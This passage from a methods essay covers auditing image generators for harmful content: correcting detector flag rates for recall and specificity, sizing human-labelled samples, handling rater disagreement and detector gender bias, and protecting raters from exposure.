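The denominator also determines how much the correction magnifies errors. For NudeNet, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes about 1.8 points in the corrected rate. For Q16 on the same nudes, the denominator is only about 0.05, so the same error becomes about 20 points. The correction can't make up for a detector that barely responds to the harm in question. If recall and specificity add up to exactly one, the denominator is zero and the flag rate carries no information about the true rate, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

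The recall figure must also refer to the same unit as the flag rate. For NudeNet, a recall measured per image can't correct a total of detected body parts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model used to find faults in customer-service conversations, acknowledges that its own correction combines recall for types of fault with a flag rate for single turns. It therefore calls the result an order-of-magnitude illustration.

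### When recall changes after tuning

Suppose the flag rate falls from 30% to 5% after safety fine-tuning. The next table applies the correction with NudeNet's DataIGM figures, then repeats it for a generator on which recall has dropped to 0.20.

| | Flag rate | Recall | Corrected rate | Fall in corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30% | 0.569 | 52.6% | |
| After, recall unchanged | 5% | 0.569 | 8.4% | 84% |
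| After, recall lower | 5% | 0.20 | 24.1% | 54% |

If recall is unchanged, the corrected fall is 84%, almost the same as the raw fall of 83%, because the correction raises both rates by similar proportions. Such a correction would make a paper look rigorous without testing whether the generator had shifted towards images that the detector misses. If it has, the true fall could be as small as 54% in this example, which would leave almost three times as much harm as a fall of 84%. A recall of 0.20 is plausible, since NudeNet counted only 19% to 35% as much nudity as people did after five ordinary erasure methods.

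A borrowed recall figure can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model grade biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, so the shared correction magnified the error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

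Fiedler's task is grading text, but the formula is the same. His results limit a more optimistic claim by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction stays valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. In an image audit, this condition would mean that the detector misses the same share of painted nudes as of photographic ones, which is in doubt. One remedy is to apply the correction separately to each kind of image, but that requires knowing each kind's share of all the images, and recall must still be stable within each kind.

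Measuring recall again on the tuned generator is safer, and it often makes the correction unnecessary because the same labels can give the harm rate directly. Suppose people label a random sample of 415 images from that generator and find 100 harmful ones, of which the detector had flagged 20. The labels alone give a harm rate of 24%, with an interval of about 20% to 28%. Using the labels only to estimate recall, and then correcting the 5% flag rate, also gives 24%, but with a wider interval of about 17% to 36%.

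A method called PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference) uses the detector to sharpen the human figure:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (flag rate on all images − flag rate in the sample).

If people find harm in 8% of 500 random images, and the detector flags 6% of the same 500 but only 5% of all the images, the sample probably contains slightly too much harm. With *λ* at 0.9, the method subtracts 0.9 times that one-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 7.1%. It chooses *λ* to reduce the variance. As the detector's flags become less informative, *λ* moves towards zero and the estimate approaches the rate from the human labels alone. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

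A reader who has only a published flag rate and can't label any images can still use the Rogan-Gladen formula. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values when there are no validation data. With specificity at 0.9976, a 5% flag rate corresponds to 6.4% harm if recall is 0.75 and 24.1% if it is 0.20, and giving that range is fairer than giving either number alone.

### False alarms and impossible results

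At low flag rates, the correction depends heavily on specificity. If NudeNet's specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.9976, false alarms alone would produce a 5% flag rate, and the corrected harm rate would be zero instead of 8.4%.

A small sample of harmless images isn't enough to distinguish such values. One false alarm among 50 harmless images implies a specificity of 0.98 and a corrected rate of 5.5%. With two false alarms the corrected rate is 1.9%, and with three it is −2.0%. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example. A rapid test found HIV in 5.3% of 225 pregnant women, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the specificity estimate, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

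Negative rates also occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, sets such values to zero. That is reasonable for a final estimate, but a paper should report the change, because a negative result can come from chance or from measuring specificity on images unlike the ones in the test. In the second case, rounding to zero would hide the mismatch and make the generator look perfectly safe.

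### How many images to check

If raters look at 300 randomly chosen unflagged images and find no harm, the true share of harmful ones could still be about 1%. With a share of exactly 1%, the chance of finding none is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

which is why 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of images, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Finding a single harmful image among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

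Whether a 1% upper limit is good enough depends on the flag rate. Suppose a detector correctly flags 15 of 4,703 images, and raters find nothing harmful in a sample of 300 from the other 4,688. Up to 1% of those 4,688, or about 47 images, could still be harmful. The detector could therefore have missed about three times as many harmful images as it flagged, and its recall could be as low as 24%. But the sample would rule out a harm rate of 5% across all the images, which may be all the paper needs to show.

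A flag rate of zero also needs to be checked with human raters. *Catching One in Five* argues that without independent human data, a judge's rate of 0% puts no upper bound on the true rate. That is correct when recall is unknown, but if an audit had shown that recall on this generator was at least 20%, no flags in 1,000 images would put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the harm rate.

These limits assume that the images are independent, but ten images from the same prompt are not. If the correlation between images from the same prompt is 0.5, 300 images from 30 prompts provide about as much information as 55 independent images, and the upper limit after a clean sample rises from 1% to about 5%. Taking one image from each of 300 prompts avoids this loss.

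When an audit must use several images per prompt, a cluster bootstrap gives more accurate intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses one for comments grouped by paper. The method draws whole papers at random with replacement, redraws the classifier's recall and specificity to reflect their uncertainty, and recalculates the corrected rate. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. An image audit would draw whole prompts instead of papers.

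Labels for measuring recall and specificity can be split unevenly between harmful and harmless images. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of about ten of each, then adding labels where they would narrow the interval most. By their formula, an even split is about right for the 8.4% example, but when recall is 0.20, the best split is roughly five harmful images for every two harmless ones.

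### When the raters disagree

Human labels are the standard in all these calculations, but people disagree about what is harmful. Fleiss' kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave an image the same label. Chance agreement is the share expected if raters assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Given how often each label appears in the final data, the kappa of 0.47 in the *UnsafeBench* preprint, which Qu and colleagues call moderate, means two raters agreed on roughly 66% of images. The published version's kappa of 0.697 would mean about 81%.

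Kappa is hard to compare across generators because it depends on how common harmful images are. If raters call 40% of images harmful, a kappa of 0.47 corresponds to 75% agreement. If they call only 5% harmful, the same kappa corresponds to 95% agreement. But when one rater calls an image harmful, another agrees only about half the time at the 5% rate, compared with 68% of the time at the 40% rate. An audit should therefore report kappa and raw agreement for each generator, along with how often raters agree on images that at least one of them called harmful.

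Some disagreement comes from vague definitions or carelessness, and some from people's different standards. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities to rate 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt. Every image had 20 to 30 raters. Their agreement score, also corrected for chance, was only 0.24. The researchers had picked images that divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

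The differences between groups of raters were real but mostly small. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. Both gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image. In simulated panels of five, women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men, out of 250 to 450, for each kind of harm.

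The make-up of the panel matters most for images that express bias. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that diverse raters saw problems in biased images that experts had judged acceptable, and that disagreement was lower for sexual and violent images. An audit of nudity probably needs a precise definition more than a perfectly balanced panel, while an audit of hateful images needs both.

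A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. Suppose all the raters call 60 images harmful, and most but not all call another 40 harmful. If the detector flags 45 of the first set and 10 of the second, its recall is 75% on the unanimous images and 55% overall. Reporting both figures shows how much of the miss rate comes from images that raters disagree about.

Rater mistakes distort the result most among unflagged images. If the final labels wrongly mark 1% of 9,500 harmless unflagged images as harmful, they add 95 misses that the detector didn't make. Checking every unflagged image marked harmful a second time would remove many of these errors, as long as the reviewers still don't know which generator made each image.

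### False alarms depend on who is in the picture

Specificity can also change after tuning, because detectors wrongly flag some people more often than others. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three detectors on thousands of ordinary photographs that they treated as safe. On web images from Google's Conceptual Captions, a CLIP-based classifier released by LAION flagged 18.5% of pictures of women and 0.7% of pictures of men. Most of the flagged women were doing everyday things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera.

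The size of the gap depends on the detector and the images. The same classifier flagged 5.1% of women and 0.8% of men in MSCOCO, another photo collection. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 5.5% of women and 4.1% of men in the web images, and almost equal shares in MSCOCO. All three detectors also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, though there were far fewer pictures of people with darker skin. Any mildly suggestive web images are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 18.5% to 0.7%. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced LAION's classifier, and the maps centred on women's faces. In one picture, the woman's face influenced the classifier more than a much less dressed man beside her.

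A detector that wrongly flags women more often than men can distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose half of a generator's harmless images show women and half show men. At the error rates LAION's classifier has on web images, it would wrongly flag 9.6% of them. If fine-tuning reduced the share of women to 20%, the false-alarm rate would drop to 4.2%. The generator would look safer because it drew fewer women, even if it produced as much harmful content as before.

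Leu and colleagues didn't test NudeNet or Q16, so these percentages don't describe those detectors. Auditors can check for the same problem by recording the apparent gender, age and skin tone of the people in harmless images. They can then report specificity for each group and how common each group is before and after tuning.

### Protecting the raters

Labeling harmful images can hurt the people who do it. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators who saw such content daily reported more distress and symptoms of secondary trauma than those who saw it less often. Between a quarter and a third of the moderators in that study and an earlier one had moderate to severe distress. An audit of a few hundred images involves much less exposure than a moderator's job, so these figures don't predict the effects on raters, but they are a good reason to limit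 how much each rater sees.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) draws lessons from actors, therapists and war photographers for people who test AI systems. It recommends treating exposure like a dose of radiation, preparing people for what they will see, varying their work and giving them time to talk about it afterwards, and it places the responsibility on employers. Annotators for *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, received only 50 items a day and had a daily 15-minute well-being session. At that pace, one person would need 24 working days to label the 1,200 images that the invented audit above would require for two generators. Nine people could give each image three labels in eight days.

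Qu and colleagues labelled all their images themselves to avoid exposing anyone else to them. This meant that three people produced more than 25,000 labels, and researchers who know what they hope to find aren't ideal raters. Rastogi and colleagues instead recruited paid participants, who could choose to view or skip each image before seeing it. An audit that allows skipping should report how many images people skipped, because the worst ones may be missing from the results.

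Altering images before people view them might also reduce harm to raters. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) study this approach for moderators in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. Raters in an audit would need to be able to turn the alteration off, because it could hide small or indistinct content that they have to judge. A generator can produce images that are illegal to view or keep, so the researchers need legal advice and a plan for stopping and reporting before they open the first file.
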